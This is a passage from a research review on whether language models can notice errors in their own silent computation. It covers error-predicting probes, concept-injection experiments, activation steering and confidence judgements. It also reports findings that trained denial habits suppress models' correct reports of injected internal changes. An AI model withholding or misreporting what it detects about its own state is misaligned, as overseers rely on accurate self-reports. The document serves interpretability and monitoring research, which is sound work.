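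One of their own experiments suggests that the probe mainly separates hard problems from easy ones. They had Qwen2.5-3B attempt each problem 12 times and used the probe to pick the attempt it scored as least likely to be wrong. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random attempt and 75% for the most common answer. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems. If the probe could separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem as well as an AUROC of 0.95 suggests, it should have come much closer to 88%.

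The researchers also compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. On average, wrong attempts had higher error scores in four models, though only very slightly in one of them, and lower scores in the DeepSeek model. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong attempts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, gives a similar warning about difficulty but a more favourable result within problems. Early in the reasoning, the activations added little information about correctness across questions once the author had allowed for difficulty, but they separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

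Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to repair the model's reasoning. Steering away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Blending in activations from correct solutions made the output incoherent and, at one setting, reduced the 3B model's accuracy to zero. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". That conclusion is too broad, because the experiments only tested whether the edits fixed the answers. The signal could still affect how confident the model says it is.

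A probe that can predict that an answer will be wrong may also be unable to locate the error. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this on two Qwen3 reasoning models in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They stopped each wrong solution at many points and had the model continue several times from each point. If some continuations from before a step succeeded but almost none from after it did, they counted that step as the one that ruined the solution. An example is a sign error that the model never recovers from.

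Their main probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used 11 features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The activations therefore added only a little to what the text already showed. For the larger model, the probe rated 81% of the solutions that a single step had ruined as at least 50% likely to be right. It made the same mistake on 47% of the wrong solutions that the model could still have rescued at every point.

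No single probe located the step that ruined the solution better than a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length. In the larger model, the probe's estimate was slightly lower at that step than at others in similar positions, but the researchers didn't detect this difference in the smaller model. So these probes can often detect that an answer is wrong, but they give little help in finding the step that caused the error.

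Probes do better when the error is a false statement. Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave older Llama-family models chains of reasoning that continued with either a true step or a false one, such as the claim that coral polyps perform photosynthesis. They fitted probes to individual attention heads, the units within a layer that carry out attention, and the best probes separated true from false steps with up to 85% accuracy. But a step can lead a solution into a dead end without stating anything false. The method also needs a written statement, which an error in silent computation doesn't produce.

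### Does backtracking reflect a change inside?

Reasoning models often write that they have made a mistake or want to reconsider. This could be a habit of style or reflect a real change in what the network is about to answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to track which multiple-choice option DeepSeek R1 would eventually choose, and another model to mark each point where R1 backtracked, reconsidered, or had a sudden realisation.

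In 215 of 522 responses to general-knowledge questions, the probe was at least 90% confident of the final choice throughout. The model changed course in 2.0% of the steps in these responses, compared with 4.5% in the others. For backtracking alone, the rates were 0.1% and 0.3%. Changes of course are more common when the model is internally unsure, which suggests many are genuine. But they also occur when the probe stays confident, so the paper's statement that they appear "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief is too strong.

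In one response about Python, the model leaned towards the wrong option until it identified a difference between two versions of the language. The text and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time, but this didn't hold as a general pattern. R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large internal shift as at other times on general-knowledge questions, but not on graduate-level science questions. In GPT-OSS 120B, the written change seemed to come before the internal one. The results for both models depended on how the researchers defined a shift.

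Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use something like the post-answer signal to trigger backtracking. The mixed timing results neither support this idea nor rule it out. The probe in *Reasoning Theater* tracks which answer the model favours, and that can change without any signal that the model's earlier work was faulty.

### Noticing without the J-space

The J-space, the small part of an activation that the J-lens describes in words, largely determines what a model can report. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that a model can detect something odd without relying on the J-space content it uses for an explicit report.

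The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages and four kinds of task. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

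If the model had compared the inserted sentence with the language named in its J-space, the French sentence should have seemed to fit. It must have used other information. That information may have been outside the J-space or in J-space content that the swap missed, since the researchers describe making the swap at the question's tokens. Either way, the model could say that something was wrong while giving a false account of the language around it. Similarly, people can sometimes tell that they made an error without being able to explain it. However, the oddity was in the text the model was reading, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can detect one in its own computation this way.

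The same paper finds possible traces of self-monitoring inside the J-space. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the J-lens. Across 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. Before the model was trained to act as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither appeared when the researchers told the model to think about the concept.

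An instruction not to think of something might evoke words about failure whether or not the model fails, so these words may not show that the model noticed its failure. The best check would be to compare trials in which the model suppressed the thought with trials in which it didn't, but it almost never succeeded with these prompts. The researchers call their interpretation tentative and say they haven't shown that the failure caused the words to appear.

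An internal sign of conflict can lead to a correction in one situation and go unreported in another. In another experiment, the researchers found pairs of options between which Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then wrote the start of its reply, choosing the option it liked less. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens immediately afterwards, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. When the researchers instead started the reply with a factual error, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

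### A fault in the work or a second look at the answer?

The post-answer signal could be a trace of something that went wrong while the model was producing the answer, or the network could be evaluating the finished answer afresh, as it would evaluate an answer from anyone else. Most of the evidence favours a fresh evaluation.

In the error-detection study, Gemma checked its answers in a new prompt, without the activations from its first attempt. Any record of a mistake in that attempt could have carried over only through the text of the answer. Rereading the question may have led the network to repeat much of the same processing, including the same mistakes.

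Gemma could also judge answers that it had not worked out itself. Kumaran and colleagues took 1,929 of the questions and showed the model wrong answers written by GPT-4o, each labelled "the candidate's answer". Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones, and 2% of those from an unrelated subject. A probe fitted to Gemma's own answers still predicted its verdicts on the clearly wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84, even though there was no earlier computation for the signal to reflect.

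Gemma endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers to these questions, a far higher rate than for any of GPT-4o's. A simpler explanation than bias towards its own work is that Gemma's errors come from questions where its knowledge was inadequate, which makes them harder for it to check. When Gemma rejected one of GPT-4o's answers and gave a different one, it was right 83% to 89% of the time, so it could usually answer those questions correctly.

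The experiments on confidence ratings are more compatible with a trace of the original work, because the model's activations as it read its answer were the same as when it first wrote it. The information at the line break came from the answer's tokens. The last of these carries both the answer's content and whatever the network computed while writing it, so the researchers couldn't separate the two there. They found no effect at the token just before the answer, which counts against a trace from the start of the process, but a trace could still form later.

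A fresh evaluation can help with recall. Kumaran and colleagues compare it to recognition in people, who may be unable to recall a name but can still tell that a suggested one is wrong. It's less clear that this would help with a silent calculation, where checking the result may require doing the calculation again. Kumaran and colleagues also describe a study by Bertolazzi and colleagues of how small models detect errors inserted into arithmetic. The models relied on attention heads that matched digits in the text, in earlier layers than those that finish the calculation. Such a check can catch two written numbers that disagree, but if a model turns 4 + 17 into 22 internally and writes only 51, the faulty 22 isn't in the text to be matched.

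## Can a model notice that its internal state has been altered?

When a model makes a natural error, researchers seldom know exactly what went wrong inside the network, so it is difficult to tell whether the model's doubt comes from a fault in its silent computation. They can avoid this problem by adding a known pattern to the model's activations without changing the text. They then know what changed, where, and by how much, and nothing in the text reveals the change.

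*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Claude models notice changes to their internal state. Lindsey used *concept injection*, adding the activation pattern for a concept such as "bread" to a running model and asking whether it noticed. The best models noticed and named the concept on about 20% of trials. Later studies found that several other models also respond to injections, but some of the apparent detection has simpler explanations.

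### Asking about an injected concept

To get the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about bread". He then subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words:

v = h("bread") − average of h(other words)

During the test, he added a multiple of v to the model's activations at one layer. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

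A reply counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept. Otherwise, the model could have noticed that it was writing about bread and inferred the injection from its own words. Naming the concept is also weaker evidence than reporting the injection, because adding the pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it has noticed anything.

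Lindsey used 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, and Opus 4.1 was most successful when the injection was about two-thirds of the way up the network. The 20% figure is for the best combination of layer and injection strength, so these models would miss most injections even under favourable conditions. They gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

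The injection may simply make the model more likely to talk about bread, and the model may claim to detect a thought because that lets it bring bread up. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections. But it did much worse when the prompt didn't mention injections and only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. It said yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injection, compared with 20% without one, and only two of its replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

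In another experiment, Lindsey tested whether a model uses its earlier activations to judge its own output. He showed it a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. He then repeated the trial with the pattern for "bread" added to the activations before the reply. Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant to say "bread", and it invented a reason. Adding the pattern only during the follow-up question didn't have this effect.

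This result bears more directly on error detection than the 20% does. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model must have used something from its state before "bread" appeared, in addition to any judgment of whether the word suited the sentence. The studies of Gemma's post-answer signal couldn't distinguish a trace of the earlier state from a fresh evaluation of the answer. The injection worked best slightly over halfway up the network, lower than in the main test, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

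### Does an injection just make the model say "yes"?

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that the models normally answered with "no". He found no increase in "yes" answers.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, did find this effect in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept into one sentence of the prompt, asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there, and compared its scores for "YES" and "NO":

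shift = (YES − NO with injection) − (YES − NO without injection)

The strongest injection at the first layer shifted the scores by 3.19 towards "YES". Adjusted for the model's usual preference for "NO", this looked like 97.3% accuracy. But the same injection shifted the scores by 3.22 on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999, so the apparent detection came entirely from a general push towards "YES". Even the adjusted accuracy overstates what the model reported, because "NO" led by 3.96 without an injection and a shift of 3.19 would usually have left it ahead.

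Lindsey's check doesn't fully rule out a smaller bias toward answering "yes" in Claude, because he counted answers and didn't measure scores. A bias might be too weak to change a firm "no" about a plain fact but strong enough to change a hesitant "no" about an injected thought.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, provide stronger evidence against a general push toward answering "yes", using Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed it and asked whether a concept had been injected, so the model had to rely on what it had stored for the earlier tokens. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the researchers added a document that explained how a model could use its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper,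 these probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%.

The probability of "yes" to plain factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, but this is a weak control. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82. If the probability of "yes" to a factual question started at 0.001%, the same push would raise it only to about 0.08%. Questions with no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better test. "Yes" started at around 50% on these, so the same push would have raised it to about 99%. It moved by at most 8 points, so a uniform push toward "yes" can't explain the result.

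An injection could still disturb some answers more than others. Answers to questions that invite a common misconception, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts they shifted more than answers to the questions about injections. Part of the apparent detection may therefore come from a more general effect on answers the model is unsure about.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a different argument, based on Gemma 3 27B, against the idea that an injection simply pushes the model towards saying "yes". If detection depended on a single "yes" direction in the activations, adding a pattern and subtracting it should have opposite effects. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and steered it from one concept towards the other, then in the opposite direction. In 23.3% of 1,000 pairs, the model reported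 an injection both times. A push towards "yes" may contribute to detection in Gemma, but it can't fully explain it.

### Finding the altered sentence

A general bias towards answering "yes" can't help a model identify where an injection was made. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one. They used each sentence in turn as the target, so a preference for a particular sentence or position couldn't raise the average score. The model was right 88% of the time when the injection was at layer 2, 76% at layer 3, and 65% at layer 4, compared with 10% for guessing. Beyond layer 8, it did no better than guessing.

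The researchers also injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again. The model was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but again only when the injection was in an early layer. From layer 15 on, accuracy averaged 47%.

These tests show that the model can use information about where an injection was and how strong it was, even though its yes-or-no answers were uninformative. But the result holds only for early layers, which weakens the comparison with self-monitoring. The lowest layers mostly encode the tokens themselves, so an injection there is rather like changing a word in the sentence, and the model may have picked the sentence that seemed strangest. Later layers hold the intermediate results that matter in silent computation, and the model couldn't locate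 injections there.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested this explanation more directly. Their prompt contained ten labelled words, and the model had to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the reply, so the model couldn't get a hint from anything it had already written. These are averages over six ways of labelling the words:

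| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

When the researchers put the concept's name into the text instead of injecting the concept, the models seldom picked out that position, so an odd word among the ten is not enough to explain the results. The models also failed to pick out the position when the researchers injected random patterns of the same size, which means the size of the disturbance isn't enough either.

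The scores would be lower for an arbitrary concept, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in an earlier round. The rate of false alarms varied widely. When the labels were digits in a random order, Llama answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

### How a disturbance becomes a report

The studies of Gemma 3 27B and of these three smaller models both describe a mechanism with two parts, but they divide it differently. In Gemma, one part detects that something is unusual and the other names the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection through *features*, which are patterns that a separately trained approximation of the network picks out of the network's activations. In the layers soon after the injection, some features respond to the disturbance, and different concepts trigger different features. These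 features suppress a shared set of features in later layers that otherwise make the model answer "no". The model names the concept using largely separate mechanisms in still later layers.

So Gemma's normal answer is "no", and an injection has to overcome that default. The default comes from the training done after the model has learned to predict text. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, training on pairs of better and worse replies helped the model tell the difference, while training on example replies didn't. The pairs didn't have to be about a particular subject.

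Denying by default can also keep a model from reporting an injection it has detected. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8% of injections at a moderate strength, up from 10.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. It both detected the injection and correctly named the concept in only 24.1% of trials. Gemma had probably learned to deny having thoughts, which suppressed many correct reports.

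Zou and colleagues studied which attention heads are involved in noticing a change and which in locating it. In each model, they searched the middle layers for sets of 32 *gate heads* that affected whether the model reported any position or said "none". They also found one or two *router heads* in a later layer that affected which position it named. To test both groups, they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from other runs. When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' from an injection at another, the model usually named the router heads' position. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the model mostly answered "none", even though the router heads' outputs still carried the location.

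A network can therefore hold information about where it was disturbed without that information appearing in its output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar loss in Qwen2.5-Coder using the logit lens. They injected the concept at layers 21 to 42 of 64. Signs of detection appeared around layer 48, and the probability of "yes" was close to 100% by layers 58 to 62, but it fell sharply in the last two or three layers. With the original prompt, the final answer was nearly always "no", so a test of the answers alone would have missed the signal.

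According to Hahami and colleagues, attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B respond to an injection at any layer, but the model fails when too few layers remain to combine their information before the rest of the network dampens the disturbance. This may be true of that model and its tasks, but it isn't a general limit, because Gemma 3 27B did best with injections at layer 37 of 62 and Opus 4.1 at about two-thirds of its depth.

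### Alterations that no word describes

A model can probably describe some alterations much better than others. Anthropic's researchers found that models named an injected concept far more often when the injection was within the J-space, the part of an activation that the J-lens can read, than when it was outside. Models also seem to detect concepts more often when those concepts are easier to put into words. In Gemma 3 27B, concepts that lay further along the direction separating detected concepts from missed ones tended to be easier to put into words, with a correlation of about 0.6.

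Lindsey also injected random patterns that didn't stand for any word. These had to be about four times as strong as the concepts in his main test before Opus 4.1 noticed any of them, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100. He also subtracted a concept's pattern instead of adding it. At the right strength, the model noticed this about as often as an ordinary injection, but it named unrelated words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania".

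Many faults in silent computation may also have no word for them. For example, a model might recall two facts correctly but combine them in the wrong way. There may be no word for the faulty connection, even though each fact has a name. These results suggest that the model would often miss such a fault. If it did notice something, it might describe it incorrectly, but its report could still be a useful warning.

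### Recovering from steering

In most injection experiments, researchers prompt the model to look for a disturbance. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) instead gave models ordinary requests for explanations and steered every token of the reply towards an unrelated topic. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while the researchers steered it towards body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

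Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered replies, and in 3.8% the new attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models restarted and improved in less than 1% of theirs. The models never restarted in 7,892 replies without steering. Another model identified restarts by looking for explicit phrases such as "wait, that's not right", so the counts leave out recoveries the models didn't mention.

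A model that restarts might be sensing the disturbance in its activations, or it might be reacting to the irrelevant text it has written. To find out, the researchers took the beginnings of replies in which the model had recovered and gave them to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. Its new attempt was better about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering. So the text alone is enough to cause a restart, and steering makes restarts less likely and less successful.

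Steering continued after a restart, so the researchers also asked how the model stayed on topic. They scored the relevance of what it wrote next under three conditions, all with steering:

| What came before | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| A passage on the right topic, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

Relevant text accounts for roughly half of the improvement over starting with nothing. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from internal mechanisms or from the wording of the correction. Their choice of examples could also explain some of it. They used replies in which the second attempt had improved on the first, which favours the model's own restarts over the newly written continuations in the other two conditions.

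There is some evidence that the model's internal features contribute to these restarts. The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between relevant and irrelevant replies. Switching them off reduced the number of restarts by 25%, while switching off other features did not reduce it. But these features could be responding to the irrelevant text, so they don't show that the model was monitoring its activations. Silent computation produces no such text before the answer, so a correction that relies on that text could not happen there.

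### An altered state or an odd input?

In Lindsey's main test, the model's state was unusual in every trial with an injection, so the model could succeed by noticing that something was odd, without sensing that the cause was internal. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tried to separate noticing something odd from sensing an internal cause. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations alone.

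When the models could report only an injected thought or nothing unusual, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern: they detected a fair number of injected thoughts and raised few false alarms. But they also reported injected thoughts in many of the trials with the strange prompt. Neither available answer described what had happened in those trials, so the researchers added an option for a manipulation of the text. With that option, Llama performed near chance, Qwen3 mostly chose the option for no manipulation, and Gemma 3 27B also failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

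This is good evidence that these models can't reliably identify the source of a disturbance. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar. When they falsely told Qwen2.5-Coder that they had retrained it on a concept, it detected injections about as well as when they described the method correctly.

A model can benefit from noticing a disturbance without knowing its source. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where that content came from. Zou and colleagues go further and count the detection of an internally caused change as introspection, provided that the report depends on the change and isn't a direct translation of it into words. A general sense that something is odd would be a useful warning of failed reasoning if reasoning errors triggered it. The tests with strange prompts don't show whether reasoning errors trigger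 that sense.

Attempts to repeat Lindsey's main result have also been mixed. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure in a model larger than the Llama that Singh and colleagues tested. Its author suspects that Anthropic's later training explains the different outcomes. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), DeepSeek 7B detected only 1.2% of injections before the researchers trained it for the task. Some failures may be due to the prompt or a trained habit of denial, since both had large effects in other models. Prompts also transfer poorly between models. The document that helped Qwen2.5-Coder lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

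In *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026), Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. He tested how much of the models' success he could explain without introspection, and how their answers related to their tendency to deny having mental states. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. He considers the question unsettled because outsiders can't run these tests on the most promising models. He thinks researchers with access now have to show that those models differ from open ones.

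Experiments on open models give good evidence that a network can detect a disturbance and use information about it, but much weaker evidence that it represents the disturbance as a fact about its own processing. Lindsey's experiment with the unintended word suggests that a model can detect more than a general oddness, but the models he used are closed.

### How an injected concept differs from a reasoning error

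An injected concept is easier to notice because it usually has nothing to do with the task, whereas an ordinary reasoning error may fit the task well. If a model computes 4 + 17 as 22, the resulting activation is what we'd expect after an addition, so a detector of unusual states may not flag it. To catch the error, the model would need some independent indication that the sum should be 21.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" shows how easily a plausible replacement can carry through to an answer. The researchers didn't ask the model whether anything seemed wrong, so it may have had some sign of the change that it didn't report. Changing 42 to 43 inside the network and then asking the model how confident it is would test error detection more directly.

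In other errors, an expected result is missing, as when DeepSeek V3 recalled atomic numbers but failed to compute their sums. An injection adds a strong pattern that shouldn't be there, and a mechanism that responds to such a pattern may not respond to a missing result.

Opus 4.1 seemed to compare a word with the model's own earlier internal state. That comparison could catch a mistake in which a model reaches 49 internally but writes 47, because the written answer doesn't match the one it was about to give. But if the model makes the error internally, reaching 22, 44 and then 51, and writes 51, the comparison would miss the error because the answers match.

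## Is the model monitoring itself or judging the question?

When a model reports low confidence in its answer of 51, it may be responding to something that went wrong in that run, or it may be rating the sum as one that models often get wrong. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because silent computation fails most often on hard questions, so a model that judges difficulty well would give much the same confidence ratings as one that monitors itself well. Especially in mathematics, most comparisons so far favour the simpler explanation, that models judge difficulty. But hardly any of them asked a model about a calculation it had just finished.

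### What would count as self-monitoring?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* sets two requirements for claiming that a model introspects: privileged access and second-order computation. Second-order computation means that the model's report comes from states that represent something about its other states, such as that an answer was a guess.

This use of "second-order" is stricter than Fleming and Daw's, which requires only a partly separate evaluation of the answer. A network could meet their requirement by solving the problem a second way and comparing the results, without representing anything about its own processing.

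Singh and colleagues use sentiment analysis to show why privileged access isn't enough for introspection. A model that labels a review as positive computes the label from its activations, as it does in every task, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on them. They also compare introspection to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

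A model could give useful warnings without meeting either requirement. Suppose it gets a certain sum right in 90 of 100 runs. A judge who sees only the sum can say 90% every time and be perfectly calibrated, but can't pick out the ten failures. That takes information that differs between runs. The written answer is one source, so a judge who works out the sum can reject 51 without seeing any activations. Privileged access becomes necessary when the answer doesn't reveal the error, as when two slips cancel and the model writes the correct answer, 49. It could also save work when checking an answer takes a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues describe a proposal by Song and colleagues that a model's report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less.

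Second-order computation matters less for producing any single warning than for covering many kinds of fault. A mechanism that lowered confidence whenever an activation became unusually large would catch faults that make activations large, but miss all others. *Can LLMs Introspect?* lists some properties that would be better evidence of self-monitoring. The internal signal should respond to different kinds of abnormal processing, and it should track the abnormality itself, not just a cue that usually accompanies it. Later parts of the network should also use the signal, for example to hedge an answer.

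*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that we shouldn't expect much self-monitoring from current training. Models mostly learn to predict text written by others, and consulting their own activations has no obvious value for that. Training on problems with checkable answers might reward self-monitoring, but a model can also recognise a fruitless line of reasoning by rereading it, just as it would with someone else's. This last point is weaker for silent computation, which produces no text to reread.

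### What a classifier can do with the input alone

One way to test for privileged access is to ask a model to predict labels drawn from its own activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examines a study by Ji-An and colleagues that did this with short sentences describing everyday actions, some of them unethical. In one version, they found the direction along which Llama 3.1 8B's activations varied most and labelled each sentence by which end its activation fell towards. They then showed the model labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. It did better than chance, which they took as evidence of introspection.

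But the activations depend on the sentence, so the labels may depend on it too. Singh and colleagues' classifiers used only the average of each sentence's bottom-layer token vectors, and they matched or beat the model when given the same number of examples.

They also tested a version of the task in which the labels came from a probe for ethical violations. They shuffled the ethical labels before fitting this probe, which broke the link between the task's labels and the meaning of the sentences. The model then did little better than always guessing the more common label. This is weaker evidence against privileged access, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a prompt even for a system that can read its own activations.

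In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues used a label that seems harder to guess from the text. They asked factual questions, often after a false claim such as that the capital of France is New York. They measured how strongly the model's activations encoded the true and false answers while it reasoned, scoring each answer by the fraction of layers and positions from which they could decode it. They sorted the scores into low, middle and high, gave the model 30 labelled examples, and asked it to predict the rest.

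Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the bottom-layer vectors for the question's subject and the false answer, such as "France" and "New York". Random guessing among the three labels would score 0.33.

| Model | Answer whose strength is predicted | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | True | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 70B | False | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | True | 0.48 | 0.57 |
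| Gemma 3 27B | False | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The comparison was uneven because the classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples, while the models had 30. Still, the results show that the two names alone are enough to match the models' performance. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers rely on simple properties such as how common the names are.

### A shared scale of difficulty

If confidence came from self-monitoring, models with different abilities should be confident about different questions. Moran and Whiting tested this using yes-or-no predictions of success from their 20 models.

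Two models can disagree often and still use the same scale. Suppose they rank ten questions identically by difficulty, but one answers yes to the easiest eight and the other to the easiest four. They disagree on four questions, and the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41. Moran and Whiting therefore used *tetrachoric correlation*, which treats each yes or no as showing whether a continuous signal reached the model's threshold. In this example, it would show that the models share a single scale and differ only in their thresholds.

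The researchers then looked for the main scales behind all the models' answers. On general-knowledge questions adapted from the SQuAD benchmark, one scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The evidence for a shared scale was also fairly strong on the other factual benchmark and on legal questions. On mathematics and scientific programming, the pattern was more complicated and violated the method's assumptions, so they treat those results as exploratory.

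They also checked whether the main scale for confidence matched the main scale for performance by calculating the correlation for all questions. They then removed questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of models succeeded or predicted success.

| Benchmark | Subject | All questions | Near-unanimous questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | General knowledge | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Omni-MATH | Mathematics | 0.43 | 0.08 |
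| MMLU-Pro | Mixed subjects | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench | Law | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Most of the link between confidence and performance came from questions that nearly all the models found easy or impossible. But we'd expect the correlation to fall somewhat when those questions are removed, just as height predicts weight less well among people of about the same height. The paper's claim that the relationship collapses across all benchmarks is also too strong. In another version of the test, which asked models whether they could have solved a problem without help, the correlation on MATH barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.34.

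Comparing pairs of models avoids the first difficulty. If one model predicts that it can solve a problem and another predicts that it can't, the first should do better on that problem. On a scale where 0 means no relationship between prediction and performance and 1 means a perfect one, the average was 0.037 for SQuAD and 0.025 for Omni-MATH. Even these small correlations disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared models of similar overall accuracy. MATH was the exception, because reasoning models were solving its problems before they replied.

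The average judgement of all 20 models also predicted a model's success better than the model's own judgement did in six of seven cases. For GPT-4o on MATH, the AUROC was 0.742 for the average and 0.630 for GPT-4o's own judgement, even though the researchers sampled that judgement 20 times. Averaging over models cancels out their individual biases, which sampling one model repeatedly doesn't do. GPT-4o may therefore still have private information about its own success, but any it has improves the prediction less than averaging over models does.

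This is good evidence that models predict their success on factual questions largely from a shared sense of which questions are difficult. It is much weaker evidence on whether they can sense a failed calculation, because no model had to judge an attempt that might have gone wrong. In the main test, the models gave their opinions before attempting the problems. The later question, whether they had needed help, went only to models that had succeeded with it.

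### Does a model predict itself better than others can?

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found evidence that models do monitor themselves. They asked Llama and Gemma each to predict labels derived from its own activations and labels derived from the other's. On 356 of 1,000 cases, chosen because the two models' scores differed, each model was better at predicting its own labels.

This advantage could also come from differences in how the models represent the input. The strength of a model's answer may depend on how familiar the names are to that model, and its own token vectors may reflect that familiarity. To rule this out, researchers would need to repeat the comparison on the same 356 cases with classifiers given only the input.

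Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tried to rule out other shortcuts. The model might have learned to associate phrases such as "according to an anonymous Reddit post" with certain labels, but accuracy fell only from 0.47 to 0.45 when the examples and the test used different kinds of phrasing. They also injected the activation for the false answer without changing the text. Gemma then predicted that this answer was strongly encoded 47% of the time, up from 17%. Across both models and both kinds of label, the injection shifted the average label by 0.52 in the expected direction, compared with 0.09 when they injected the activation for an unrelated name.

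The predictions therefore depend on specific content in the activations. But Singh and colleagues point out that a model could calculate its prediction from the names in the question, so an injection that changed its representation of a name would also change the prediction. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary computation on the injected content could explain the change, and that only an analysis of the mechanism could show that a separate second-order process exists. They still call their results supportive evidence of monitoring, while Singh and colleagues call the current evidence insufficient.

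These labels describe how strongly a model encodes an answer, not whether the answer is right. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations at the end of the question or another model's. On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

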